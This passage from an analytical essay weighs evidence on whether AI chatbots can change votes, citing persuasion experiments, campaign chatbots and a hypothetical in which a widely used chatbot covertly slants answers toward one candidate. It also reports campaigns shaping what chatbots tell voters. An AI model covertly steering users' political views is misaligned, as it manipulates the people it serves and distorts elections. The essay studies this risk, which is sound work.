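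Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most advertisements are not conversations, polls can miss for many reasons, and an effect on 0.36% of the voters contacted would be too small to detect in an election result. Tadepalli also cites the small audiences of influence operations that OpenAI has exposed, but this example leaves out operations that were never detected.

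#### The case that it could still matter

AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Campaigns have also started to use chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes some that can hold thousands of text conversations a day with voters, mostly to find out what they care about but sometimes to change their minds.

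These findings strengthen the case that AI can persuade people who engage with it, which Simon does not dispute. The more serious objection is that many people already talk to chatbots without being asked to. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate has chosen the subject and is paying attention to the answer.

Even a very small effect could matter in a close election if one company's model reached enough people. If one voter in eight consulted the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them to the same candidate, in line with Kalla's covert effect, 0.125% of all votes would change. If those votes came from the opposing candidate, the margin would move by 0.25 percentage points, enough to decide only the closest elections. The example also assumes that people change their vote as easily as their view of an economic policy, which is doubtful, and that nobody notices the bias. If people did notice,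 it could backfire, since participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who learned of the chatbot's purpose wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

Outsiders may also be able to influence a chatbot without controlling it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots tell voters about them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a left-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement. If it is correct, a campaign could reach voters through answers they requested from a source they don't associate with the campaign.

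Repeated use is less worrying than it first appears, at least when the persuasion is covert. Kalla's participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, and their opinions barely changed. Repeated open persuasion might have a larger effect, but only if people keep returning to a chatbot they know is arguing with them.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about who starts the conversation. Low response rates are a strong reason to expect little from chatbots that contact strangers, but they do not apply to chatbots that people choose to consult. To measure the risk from chatbots people consult, researchers would have to randomly vary the slant of a chatbot's answers to voters' own questions. Kalla's trial comes closest, but it covered a single economic policy, which probably comes up much less often than the candidates do in the weeks before an election.
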